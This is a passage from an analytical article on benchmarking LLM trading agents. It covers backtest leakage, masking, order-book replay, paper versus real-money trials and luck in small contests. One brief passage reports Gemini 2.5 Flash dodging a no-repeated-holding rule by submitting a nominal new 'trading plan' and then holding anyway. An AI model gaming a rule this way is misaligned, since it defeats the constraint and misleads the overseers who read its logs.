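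Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a stock for a day after a headline about good results or a raised outlook, and bet against it after a bad headline. When the test matched headlines by date and traded from close to close, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the test released each headline at its publication time and traded from the next market opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close, where trades earned an average of 1.03% under the first method and lost 0.083% under the second.

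That comparison changes both when the agent gets the news and the price at which it trades. In a separate experiment, Wang gave agents the evening headlines early but still filled their orders at the next opening, when the price already reflected the news. Their total returns were 1.4 points lower than with correct timing, a difference well within chance (the interval runs from −4.4 to +1.9). A reader of a published backtest therefore needs to know both when the agent could read each item and when its orders filled.

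Leaks like this are easy to miss in code, so Wang also built a test for them. The test replays the model's recorded answers from a finished run on copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after a chosen day. If even one byte of what the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future reached the prompt. The test caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the days were set at fixed points in the period.

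The list of stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today, and they are large partly because their shares have risen. Holding equal amounts of all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An agent that picked stocks from this list at random in 2020 would probably have beaten the market.

### Testing after the training cutoff

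The most direct way to keep a model from relying on memory is to test it on dates it can't have read about. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) chose the dates for *STOCKBENCH* after finding that GPT-5, without web search, could accurately describe how Apple's share price moved in 2021. They wanted a period that came after the models' training cutoffs and was long enough to average out short-lived noise. They chose 3 March to 30 June 2025, which has 82 trading days and includes volatile stretches and reversals.

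Each agent starts with $100,000 and can trade 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index once a day. It receives prices, recent news and, for companies it selects, figures such as the price-to-earnings ratio. Chen and colleagues ran each of 13 models three times and averaged the results. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them returned 0.4%. Eight models returned more, up to 2.5%, and five returned less, including GPT-5 with 0.3%. The paper's abstract describes most models as struggling to beat buy-and-hold, while its results section describes most as beating it. The second description fits the table better, though the margins are small.

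These margins also exclude trading costs, because the simulation charges no fees or slippage. If an agent traded a quarter of its account each day at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, it would pay about 2% of the account over the 82 days, nearly the best model's entire lead. Four months is too short to rank the models. Chen and colleagues compared a falling market (January to April 2025) with a rising one (May to August). Every agent trailed buy-and-hold in the falling market and beat it in the rising one, and GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first.

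A test period that falls after current models' training cutoffs will eventually fall before those of newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a training cutoff of January 2026 and GPT-5.6 Luna one of February 2026, so the training data for both may cover the original StockBench period. Chen and colleagues plan to keep moving the window forward. That keeps the test period after new models' cutoffs, but old and new models will have traded under different market conditions.

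### Hiding names and dates

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a long test period and hides details the model could recognise. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, uses the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, and can hide company codes, dates, both or neither. When both are hidden, a company becomes something like "asset_0006" and a date becomes a day number. If the agent asks a tool about asset_0006, the harness converts the alias to the real code, fetches the data, and translates the answer back. Returns and volatilities come from the real price series, so the agent still sees real market movements.

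To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues gave the masked data to ten models and asked them to identify the company and the date in 200 cases. The best model had the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the company and the date (to within seven trading days) right in more than 1.5% of cases. Zhu and colleagues consider the remaining leakage negligible, but it isn't zero, since five random picks from 300 names would include the right company only about 1.7% of the time.

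Replacing the real company codes with aliases changed how the agents reasoned. The benchmark supplies only price and volume data, yet when Step-3.5-Flash, the model that Zhu and colleagues tested most closely, saw real codes, it called one company a "liquor leader" and another a defensive utility, which it can only have learned from training. With aliases, it wrote about recent returns and volatility instead. In a version where the only information about the stocks was their company codes, the agent traded when it saw real codes and kept all its money in cash when it saw aliases.

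However, the returns hardly changed. With research tools, the same model's median return was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% with aliases. With a fixed table of data instead of tools, the medians were −3.61% and −3.76%. Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model, so the study shows that memory shapes an agent's reasoning but not that it inflates profits.

In their main test, Zhu and colleagues gave ten models masked data from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index, which rose 36.9%, and the best returned 85.3%. They then split each agent's return into a part common to all stocks, a part from styles such as favouring recent winners, and a remainder from choosing particular stocks. The remainder was negative for nine of the ten models and +0.2 points for the other, Claude Opus 4.7. Masking therefore solves only one problem with a backtest, because it doesn't remove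 the gains from a rising market.

Masking also removes part of the agent's task. KTD-Fin has no news or company reports, so testers can't use it without changes for an agent that researches companies. Wang keeps the headlines but replaces the names, products and well-known people in them and rescales the dollar amounts, which takes more work and leaves more clues.

### Replaying a recorded order book

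Daily prices are too coarse for testing how an agent places orders. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) therefore uses a simulator that replays recorded order books and trades from Kalshi in their original order. The first release has four episodes from January 2026, covering the price of Bitcoin, the high temperature in New York, college football and an NFL game. Together they contain about 379,000 order-book snapshots and 297,000 trades.

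In the published runs, the agent ran every five minutes. It could check the order books, its cash and its positions, then place or cancel orders. The simulator filled immediate orders from the recorded offers. A waiting order joined the queue behind the contracts already listed at its price and filled once enough recorded trades had occurred at that price. The simulator charged Kalshi's fees, including the lower rate for waiting orders. The recording never changes, so a tester can alter one line of a prompt and run the agent through the same market again.

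Arora and Malpani gave each agent $1,000 for each of four episodes. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, lost $110.62 in total, and an agent that traded at random lost $5.13. A standard rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average made $66.68, nearly all of it in the Bitcoin episode. The language model lost more than the random agent because it traded 25 times as many contracts. Its loss per contract was slightly smaller, at 5.3 cents compared with 6.2 cents. Four episodes are too few to tell much about which strategy is better, and Arora and Malpani warn that repeated tuning on so little data would produce strategies that work only on that data.

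In a replay, the agent's tools must also return only what was available at the recorded moment. Arora and Malpani suggest that an agent in the temperature episode could consult a historical weather service as of that moment. If the service returns the temperature measured later instead of that morning's forecast, the agent has the answer. An ordinary web search would leak the answer in the same way.

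### PolyBench's seven models

A replay can cover many more markets if it shows each one only once. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) collected snapshots of 38,666 Polymarket markets between 6 and 12 February 2026. About 5,100 of these had news, a recorded order book and a known outcome by the end of the study. For each of those 5,100, seven models received the date, the rules, and the prices and news at that moment, and could bet or pass.

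The simulator accepted a bet if the model stated a confidence of at least 60%. It staked $10 multiplied by the confidence and bought the recorded offers, cheapest first, until it had spent the stake. The return is total profit divided by total money spent.

| Model | Correct bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| Trinity-Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
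| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

The test is cheap, since running a model over all the markets cost at most $11.50. But the two profits are less reliable than they look. Cheng and colleagues mark individual wins of more than 1,000% on unlikely events, and a few of those can raise a whole account's return. MiMo's average return per bet was only 0.02 times the standard deviation. Even if it had made 5,100 independent bets, its average would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero, which chance could easily produce.

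The profit formula also leaves out fees, and the profits depend on small stakes. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculation with bets of up to $1,000, returns fell sharply as the larger orders used up the cheap offers. Gemini's advantage shrank as the stakes grew, while MiMo's held up until about $500. Cheng and colleagues call the benchmark contamination-proof, but this is true only for models trained before those markets settled.

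### Why a recorded market can't react

Suppose a recorded order book offers 60 YES contracts at 40 cents and 40 more at 41, and the agent buys all 100. In the recording nobody bought them, so five minutes later the same offers may still be there, and a crude simulator will let the agent buy them again. A better simulator keeps track of what the agent has taken, but it can't determine what the other traders would have done next. The seller might have come back with an offer at 43 cents, or someone else might have taken the purchase as a sign of news and bought too.

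Recorded data also can't show how other traders would have reacted to the agent's waiting orders. If the agent had actually bid 39 cents when the best bid was 38, a rival program might have matched it within a second or cancelled its own bid. More data won't help, because the agent's order was never in the recorded market.

A tester can limit the error by keeping orders small. Wang caps each order at 1% of a stock's average daily volume and adds a cost equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of that volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order at the cap costs an extra 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. This formula estimates how prices respond on average, so it can't represent a competitor who notices that the agent buys every Monday and raises the price on Sunday night.

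Replay is better suited to comparing choices. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) captured 416 situations that their trading agents had met and presented them to several models, to compare what each would have done with identical information. They state that this test provides no evidence about live profit.

### How paper accounts make agents look better

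In paper trading, as in all live trading, the agent can't rely on memorized prices because they haven't happened yet. The tester pays only for the model and the data feed, but has to wait for the market. Errors come from simulating fills, because the simulator has to estimate whether an order would have gone through and at what price, and simple estimates are usually too generous.

Prediction Arena ran four newer models with simulated money for three days, alongside its six accounts funded with real money. The simulated orders always went through, while the exchanges often rejected real ones. Zhang and colleagues say this makes a direct comparison between the two groups inappropriate. Yet they describe a simulated account's gain of 6.02% as the best return in either group.

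Filling every order can inflate the profit per trade as well as the number of trades, because the orders that fail in a real market are often the good ones. Suppose an agent tries to buy 100 contracts, each in a different market, at 42 cents including fees. Forty are bargains, with a 55% chance of paying 100 cents. The agent is mistaken about the other 60, which have only a 40% chance. A paper account fills every order, for an expected profit of 40 × 13 − 60 × 2 = 400 cents. In the real market, faster traders have already taken 30 of the 40 bargains. The agent gets the other ten and all 60 mistakes, for an expected profit of 10 cents.

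Simulators for leveraged trading can go wrong in more ways. Barton and colleagues list the flaws of their simulator for DXAP, a platform where most agents traded perpetual futures on paper at Hyperliquid's live prices. It filled every order at the mark price with no slippage. At five times leverage, slippage of 0.05% on entry and again on exit costs 0.5% of the collateral. The simulator also ignored funding payments, which can overstate or understate returns, since some positions pay funding and others receive it.

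The third flaw was that the simulator liquidated a position only when its cushion fell to 0.4% of the position. Barton and colleagues estimate that this closed positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The size of the error depends on the leverage. In the earlier example of an asset with a 10-times maximum and a 5% cushion, the real exchange liquidates a position at ten times leverage after a fall of 5.3%, and the simulator does so after 9.6%. At five times leverage, the figures are 15.8% and 19.7%, so an agent whose asset falls 17% and then recovers would keep its position in the simulator but lose it on the exchange.

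A simulator that makes trading look too profitable can still produce useful evidence when the agent loses. The DXAP agents lost about $148,000 in seven weeks even with all fees left out, and realistic fills would almost certainly have made the loss worse. A paper loss is therefore fairly convincing. A paper profit needs a second test, and a cheap one is to send a few dozen very small real orders alongside the paper ones and compare how many fill and at what prices.

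### What real money adds

With a funded account, the exchange decides which orders fill, charges the actual fees and applies its own liquidation rules. Other traders, including other agents, can respond to the agent. In an earlier project by the same group, users funded 3,505 agents with real cryptocurrency to trade 12 tokens. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour, according to Barton and colleagues. In paper trading, all of them could have bought at the displayed price, regardless of how many had already bought.

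Real money also attracts attackers. Nobody has a reason to plant a fake announcement to fool an agent that trades on paper, or to trick it into sending its balance elsewhere, so paper trading doesn't expose the agent to real attempts at theft.

Trials with real money can be expensive. The six Kalshi accounts in Prediction Arena lost about $14,400 between them. A live trial also can't be repeated. Wang notes that models released after LiveTradeBench's 50 days of live trading can't take part in that trial. Each trial also covers only one stretch of history, so an agent may do well simply because the market suited it.

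A real-money trial is good evidence about fills and fees, but it doesn't establish that the model has anything at stake. Some people expect real money to change the model's behaviour as well, and Zhang and colleagues write that their benchmark shows how models behave "under real financial pressure". That pressure is on the people who fund the accounts. The model has no savings, and a loss appears in its prompt only if the harness includes it. A paper account can put the same number there.

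A model might act differently when it believes the money is real. A tester can check this without risking money by running copies of the agent on paper accounts and telling only half of them that the money is real.

### The cheapest setting for each claim

| Claim | Cheapest adequate setting | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The harness reads the market correctly and sends valid orders | Replay | Model memory does no harm here |
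| One model makes better choices than another in the same situations | Replay | Situations from after both training cutoffs, with small orders |
| A trading rule written by a model works | Backtest | Data from after the model's cutoff, because it may have written the rule from memory |
| The agent forecasts better than the market | Live forecasts, with no orders | Market price recorded at the same moment |
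| The agent's strategy loses money | Paper trading | A simulator that errs in the agent's favour |
| The agent's strategy makes money | Real money | Stakes of the size in the claim |
| The agent can run for weeks unattended | Paper trading for software faults; a small real account for rejected orders and attacks | A log of every intervention |
| Believing that money is real changes the model's behaviour | Paper trading | Identical agents, with only that statement changed |
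| Users would make money | Real accounts | All users, including those who gave up |

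## Running a trial with real money

A tester who keeps adjusting the set-up while watching the balances can influence the result without meaning to. To prevent this, testers should finish a written plan before the first order. The plan should fix the capital, the markets, the prompt, the tools, how often the agent makes decisions, the position limits, the stopping rule and the interventions that people may make. The two best-known trials, Alpha Arena and Prediction Arena, show how much these choices matter.

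### The two trials and their results

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published during the season, says the aim was to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. The company expected none of the models to do well and warned that early successes might be luck.

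Two of the six AI models in the trading tournament made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports different losses for the other four.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, from Protos' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | – |
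| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The two versions differ by more than $1,000 for three of the models and rank Gemini and Grok in opposite order. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which agrees with Protos.

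Season 1.5 followed in November and December 2025, with eight models trading US technology stocks in four competitions. The competitions involved trading on a variety of signals, trading defensively, reacting to rivals and using high leverage. Each model started each competition with $10,000. Together the models lost about a third of the capital, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the competition where it knew how its rivals were doing.

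Prediction Arena, from the company Arcada Labs, ran on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Its six models were a generation newer than most in Alpha Arena's first season, and all of them lost money. The third column below is calculated from the balances Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model | 12 January to 14 February | 15 February to 9 March | Whole trial | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 361 |
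| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 424 |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 129 |
| Average | −13.8% | −11.4% | −23.9% | |

Grok 4.20 led at the end of the first period and GLM-4.7 at the end of the trial. The order changes much more if each period is ranked separately. The two models that lost most before mid-February lost least afterwards, and the rank correlation between the two periods is about −0.8. They may have lost less simply because they were trading less by then, since Zhang and colleagues mention the decision to keep trading as one source of the later differences.

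Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe a stable ranking of the factors that make an agent succeed, with accurate first predictions at the top. They base the claim of stability on the models' accuracy ranking, which is similar over all 57 days and over the first 34. The longer period includes the shorter one, so some resemblance was almost certain. A better check would compare the first 34 days with the last 23.

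The main choices behind these results were as follows.

| Choice | Alpha Arena, season 1 | Prediction Arena, Kalshi accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10,000 per model, with leverage | $10,000 per model, no leverage |
| Markets | Perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies | Event contracts from 29 chosen series |
| Information | Market figures and the agent's account | Market and account data, recent results, web search |
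| Tools | None; the harness turned the model's answer into orders | Search, notes and trading |
| Time between decisions | 2 to 3 minutes | 15 to 45 minutes |
| Position limits | The model chose its size and leverage | 15% of the account per market |
| Interventions | None, according to Nof1 | No overrides of trades, but people monitored the runs |

### Capital and exposure

Equal capital doesn't give agents equal exposure. On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's account in Alpha Arena was worth $10,259 and held $12,387 worth of the cryptocurrency XRP. The model then bought 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, at 20 times leverage. This brought the account's total exposure to nearly eight times its value, according to trade details published by Nof1.

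The model's order included a stop-loss, an instruction to close the position if the price fell to a stated level. At that level, about 1.5% below the purchase price, the account would have lost roughly $1,000, or a tenth of its value. Instead, the price rose 2.75% in under 16 hours and reached the model's profit target, and the position closed automatically for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

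That one trade added 18% to the account, which was up 23% shortly before the exit. Two weeks later the account had lost 31% of its starting capital according to Protos, or 42% according to ForkLog. A few trades like this can decide the result of a 17-day contest.

The models also differed in how much they bet. Nof1 observed that Qwen's positions were often several times as large as those of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Equal stakes per trade, as in Prophet Arena, would remove this difference. If the test includes choosing the stake, the harness should log total exposure at every decision so that readers can see whether an account grew through better choices or larger bets.

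Whoever pays for the trial should be ready to lose much of the money. The agents in the first season lost $17,700 of their $60,000, according to ForkLog. The agents in Prediction Arena lost almost a quarter of their money without leverage.

### Markets, information and tools

A trial can include many kinds of markets and still produce trades mostly in one. Prediction Arena's 29 series covered seven categories, from stock indices to award shows, and only five of the series were about weather. But daily temperature contracts settle so often that weather made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial worked largely as a weather-forecasting benchmark. A tester can avoid this by counting how many contracts each series will settle during the trial and capping each category's share of the trades.

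Alpha Arena had a similar problem because the prices of large cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. An agent that bought all six was making something close to one large bet.

The information an agent gets limits what the result can show. In Alpha Arena the agents saw prices, volumes, technical indicators (formulas that summarise recent price movements) and their own accounts, but no news and no history of their past decisions. According to ForkLog, Azhang said after the season that Nof1 had deliberately put the models in a difficult position, since language models handle series of numbers badly. The losses are therefore weak evidence about agents that read company reports or search the web.

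Prediction Arena's agents could search the web, but Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how much a model researched and how well it performed. With only six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so research may have helped without the trial detecting it. To find out whether a tool helps, a tester should run the same model with and without it.

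### The prompt

Nof1 found in its trial runs that small changes to the prompt altered what the agents did. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and labeled them that way, but several models read them in the opposite order, which makes a rising market look like a falling one. Another early prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and some models hesitated because the terms could have meant different amounts. Nof1 fixed both problems before the season. A tester who missed them might have attributed the resulting errors to poor trading ability.

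Nof1 made larger changes because of fees. In the early runs, the agents traded so often for such small gains that fees dominated their results. Nof1 then required an exit plan for each trade, encouraged fewer and larger positions, allowed leverage, and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence.

Not all of these changes address the problem. Suppose a position has exposure N, the price moves by a fraction m in the agent's favour, and each order costs a fraction k of the exposure. Buying and selling then gives a profit of

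N × (m − 2k).

Leverage increases N, but it can't turn a move smaller than 2k into a profit. Waiting for larger price moves can.

Tying position size to confidence makes confident models bet more without making them trade better. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and Nof1 writes that confidence seemed unrelated to trading performance. Qwen won the season and GPT-5 came last, but in a different fortnight larger bets could have caused Qwen heavy losses.

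The plan should include the model settings as well as the prompt. Nof1 ran each model at its highest available reasoning level, except for Qwen3-Max, the eventual winner, which ran without reasoning. Nof1 also kept the system prompt private, so other researchers can't repeat the trial exactly.

The safest approach is to develop the prompt in separate practice runs, then freeze it and save the full text. Zhang and colleagues say they refined their prompt as they saw agents fail, for instance by changing how it presented losing patterns and position sizes. Any such change after 12 January would have been an intervention.

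### How often the agent decides

Each Alpha Arena agent made a decision every two to three minutes, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 decisions in 17 days. Most changed nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed its bitcoin position 443 times in a row and kept it each time. Each review costs money to run the model and gives the agent another chance to abandon a sound plan, so a short interval makes sense only if the relevant information changes that quickly.

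A longer interval can leave the agent with stale prices. Prediction Arena fetched prices only at the start of each cycle, so they could be out of date by the time the agent decided. The harness should fetch the price again just before it sends the order and log both prices.

The interval doesn't determine how often an agent trades. In the season 1.5 competition that Grok 4.20 won, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, according to Business Standard. Forcing agents to trade a minimum amount can distort the results. Nof1 once tried a rule that barred an agent from holding its positions more than three times in a row. Its test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noted in its reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then submitted a new "trading plan", which counted as a different action, and went back to holding. The log therefore showed a change of plan that the model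 had made only because of the rule.

### Position limits

Prediction Arena's 15% cap applied to each market separately, so it did little to limit simultaneous losses in several related markets. Grok 4.20's account reached $11,555 on 6 February after 17 days of correct weather and financial predictions. On 11 February, it fell from $10,196 to $9,279 in about five hours as several related positions settled against it. Zhang and colleagues call this the trial's largest single-session drop.

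If an agent bets 15% of its account on a warm day in each of four cities, and the same weather system covers all four, it has staked 60% on roughly one forecast without breaking the limit on any single contract. A second limit should therefore cover groups of contracts that depend on the same event, and the tester has to define these groups before the trial starts.

In Alpha Arena, an agent could close a position but couldn't add to it or sell part of it. An agent that became slightly less confident had to either keep its whole position or close it. A harness with this rule can't measure how well a model adjusts its exposure as news arrives.

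### When the trial starts and ends

Two days into Alpha Arena's first season, DeepSeek had $14,038, a gain of 40% from 18 transactions, according to CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025). At one point its profit exceeded $13,000, according to ForkLog, but it finished the season with a gain of $489. DeepSeek could look like a spectacular success or an average one, depending on when the trial stopped. A tester who can stop whenever the results look convincing will tend to stop after a lucky run.

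The plan should state the exact minute of the final valuation, the price to use, and whether the harness closes all positions first. The balance of a highly leveraged account can change a lot within an hour, so two people who copy the leaderboard at different times may record different results. That could explain why ForkLog and Protos disagree, although neither outlet gives a reason.

It should also state which runs count. Before the main trial, Prediction Arena tested the Grok 4.20 checkpoint for 23 days, and its account rose 10.9%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as their only profitable run with real money on Kalshi. The same model then lost 20.0% in the main trial. They report both results, but a developer who stopped after the first could have truthfully advertised a profitable agent.

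Results for Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena could be measured over three periods. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that uses the season's data, lists a test phase from 12 November 2025, the official season from 20 November to 3 December, and continued trading until 12 December, all under the same rules. More data is useful, as long as the organisers name the official period beforehand.

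The same applies to splitting a trial into phases. Zhang and colleagues write that their two phases "emerged naturally from the data". Anyone who picks the dividing date after seeing the balances can make one model look like an early leader and another like a strong finisher.

Selective reporting can also happen across trials. According to Business Standard, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 market contests for AI models and found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The plan should therefore commit the tester to publishing the results of every account, including those that crashed.

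### Interventions and outsiders

During a long trial, an exchange may go offline, a model provider may withdraw a version, or the harness may send the same order twice. The plan should specify which problems allow a person to step in, what that person may do (such as restart the software or cancel a duplicate order), and whether the affected trades stay in the score. A tester who decides afterwards which trades to count may be tempted to remove a faulty trade that lost money and keep one that made money.

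To keep the comparison fair, an emergency stop should trigger at a fixed loss threshold, written into the harness and the same for every agent. If a person instead chooses to halt an agent after it has lost 30%, the final balance also reflects that person's decision, because the account can no longer recover or fall further.

Trials that use unreleased models are hard for outsiders to repeat. Prediction Arena, for example, ran a checkpoint of Grok 4.20 (a version saved during development) under the name "mystery-model-alpha". The plan should record the exact version of each model, but outsiders can repeat the trial only if the provider keeps that version available.

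Publishing trades as they happen helps outsiders check them, since anyone can compare Hyperliquid's public records with the reported results. But Nof1 also showed the prompts live, including each agent's stop-loss and liquidation prices. Other traders could copy an agent or try to push the price to the level where it must sell. Pushing the price is hard with bitcoin and much easier with a thinly traded token. Delaying publication by a day or so keeps most of the benefit of outside checking.

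People also bet on who would win the contest. Struct listed a contract on whether Qwen3-Max would win season 1.5, with 167 traders and about $26,000 in volume. The contract paid according to the account values on Nof1's leaderboard, so anyone with access to the harness could have profited by influencing the result. Nothing suggests that anyone did. Organizers can reduce this risk simply by banning staff from such bets and keeping a log of who can change the software.

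### The gap between Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction Arena's models also traded real money on Polymarket from 9 February to 9 March 2026. They could search the whole exchange there, instead of only choosing from the fixed list as they did on Kalshi. Their Polymarket accounts lost between 0% and 2.7%. The average loss over those weeks was 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this contrast that platform design has "a profound effect on which models succeed".

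The reported loss of 22.6% since 9 February doesn't fit the paper's table. The six Kalshi accounts held an average of $8,620 on 14 February and $7,605 at the end. To lose 22.6%, they would have needed an average of about $9,830 on 9 February. That would mean they lost under 2% in the first four weeks of the trial and then 12% in the next five days.

The paper's account of those weeks makes this very unlikely. Gemini 3 Pro's balance declined steadily from its second day, and Grok 4.1 had two of the three largest single-session losses of the trial, on 2 and 5 February. Grok 4.20's balance did fall sharply after 9 February, but not by enough to make it likely. Even if Grok 4.20 still had its record balance of $11,555 on that date, and the other five accounts had the same balances as on the 14th, the six together would have lost about 15% by 9 March.

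The stated figure is close to the average loss since January, 23.9%, so someone most likely measured the loss from the original $10,000 instead of the balance on 9 February. The true loss for the window was probably between 11% and 15%.

GPT-5.2's maximum drawdown in the table is also wrong or needs explaining. It is listed as 18.4%, but the account lost 20.5% over the trial. The fall from the starting balance to the final one is a drawdown, so the maximum must be at least 20.5%, unless the calculation left out the opening balance.

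The difference between 11 to 15% and 1% is still large, but the agents also traded much less on Polymarket. They made 481 trades there in 28 days, or about 17 a day, compared with 51 a day on Kalshi over the whole trial. Grok 4.1 made no trades on Polymarket, so its return of 0% raises the average there.

Fewer trades explain only part of the difference, because the average loss per trade was also smaller on Polymarket, at about $1.40 compared with $4.90 on Kalshi (assuming $10,000 in each account). This may be because the agents placed smaller orders on Polymarket. If the average order was $30 there and $100 on Kalshi, for example, they would have lost just under 5% of the money they staked on each exchange, and traded about equally well on both. The paper doesn't report the amounts staked, so readers can't tell whether order size explains the smaller losses.

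Results from the four newer models that traded pretend money for three days in March don't support the claim either. Their average return was −0.7% on Kalshi and −0.9% on Polymarket, without the large advantage for Polymarket seen in the main trial. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed that pattern, losing 0.1% on Kalshi and 10.1% on Polymarket. However, three days are too few to establish anything.

The models lost much less on Polymarket in those weeks, but the data don't show how much of the difference came from searching for markets rather than from lower activity, different subjects, different fees and possibly smaller orders. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's objection to using profit as a score still holds, but the gap they quoted to support it is too large.

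Zhang and colleagues propose a controlled comparison of the two platforms, again with a fixed list on Kalshi and open search on Polymarket. This design would still change the exchange and the format together. A cleaner test would run identical agents on one exchange, give half of them a fixed list and let the other half search, then compare profit per dollar staked.

### Foreign exchange and newer models

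HKU Business School's release *Testing AI in the Real World* (14 July 2026) describes a later trial, Agentic Trader, in which ten models traded currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals. The trial began in April 2026, and the results cover six weeks. Each agent started with $100,000 and had the same data, tools and leverage settings. The release refers to live markets but doesn't say whether the $100,000 was real, so these results may belong with paper trading.

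Returns ranged from +9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite also did well, GPT-5.4 finished near break-even, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a substantial loss. HKU Business School credits Qwen with the strongest return in its headline finding and in one paragraph, but credits Kimi in another.

The agents chose their own exposure, although the researchers say they held everything constant except the models' capabilities. DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low. The 25-point gap between first and last place therefore partly reflects how much risk the agents took, as in Alpha Arena.

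HKU Business School also reports that more trading didn't mean more profit. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made over 1,000 trades, compared with 500 to 800 for the three best models. Grok 4.20 likewise won season 1.5 with only 158 trades. But a low trade count isn't a sign of a good agent. In Prediction Arena, Grok 4.1 traded least and lost most, because it placed large bets that were usually wrong.

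Qwen models won both this trial and Alpha Arena's first season, but this is weak evidence that their developer, Alibaba, makes better traders. If every model in a ten-model contest had the same chance, the developer of an earlier winner would win again one time in ten. DeepSeek's models came second in Alpha Arena's first season and last in this trial. The model versions, markets and rules also differed, so the two results can't be combined into a record for either company.

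All of these trials tested models released before mid-2026. The first season of Alpha Arena used 2025 models, and the newest models in Prediction Arena and Agentic Trader date from early 2026. These models' losses don't show how a newer model would trade. To test one, a researcher can reuse an old harness with its prompt, tools and limits unchanged, but the market will be different, so an older model has to run alongside the new one for comparison.

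## Telling skill from luck

Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena's first season with a gain of 22% in 17 days. To judge whether the model showed skill, a reader needs to estimate how well the best of six agents would have done by luck alone.

### The best of six agents

Suppose each agent's account has a daily volatility of 5% (the standard deviation of its daily returns), no agent has any skill, and trading is free. If one day's return has no bearing on the next, volatility grows with the square root of the number of days. Ignoring compounding, the standard deviation of the final return is

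5% × √17 ≈ 20.6%.

An unskilled agent should break even on average. But the highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of six unskilled agents should finish about 1.27 × 20.6% ≈ 26% up on average. Qwen's 22% return is slightly below that, and the best of six unskilled agents would match or beat Qwen's return 59% of the time.

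| Unskilled agents | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected best after 17 days at 5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 12% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 32% |
| 32 | 2.07 | 43% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 52% |

The assumed daily volatility of 5% is not excessive. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's volatility between February and August 2026 was 47.5% a year, or about 2.5% a day. An agent's account would therefore have a daily volatility of about 5% if the agent held bitcoin worth twice the account, and the Alpha Arena agents often held more than that. DeepSeek's gain of 40% in the first two days would be nearly six standard deviations at 5% a day, so its account must have been much more volatile.

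The agents also weren't independent, because they all traded the same six coins. If their returns had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best return would fall to about 18%.

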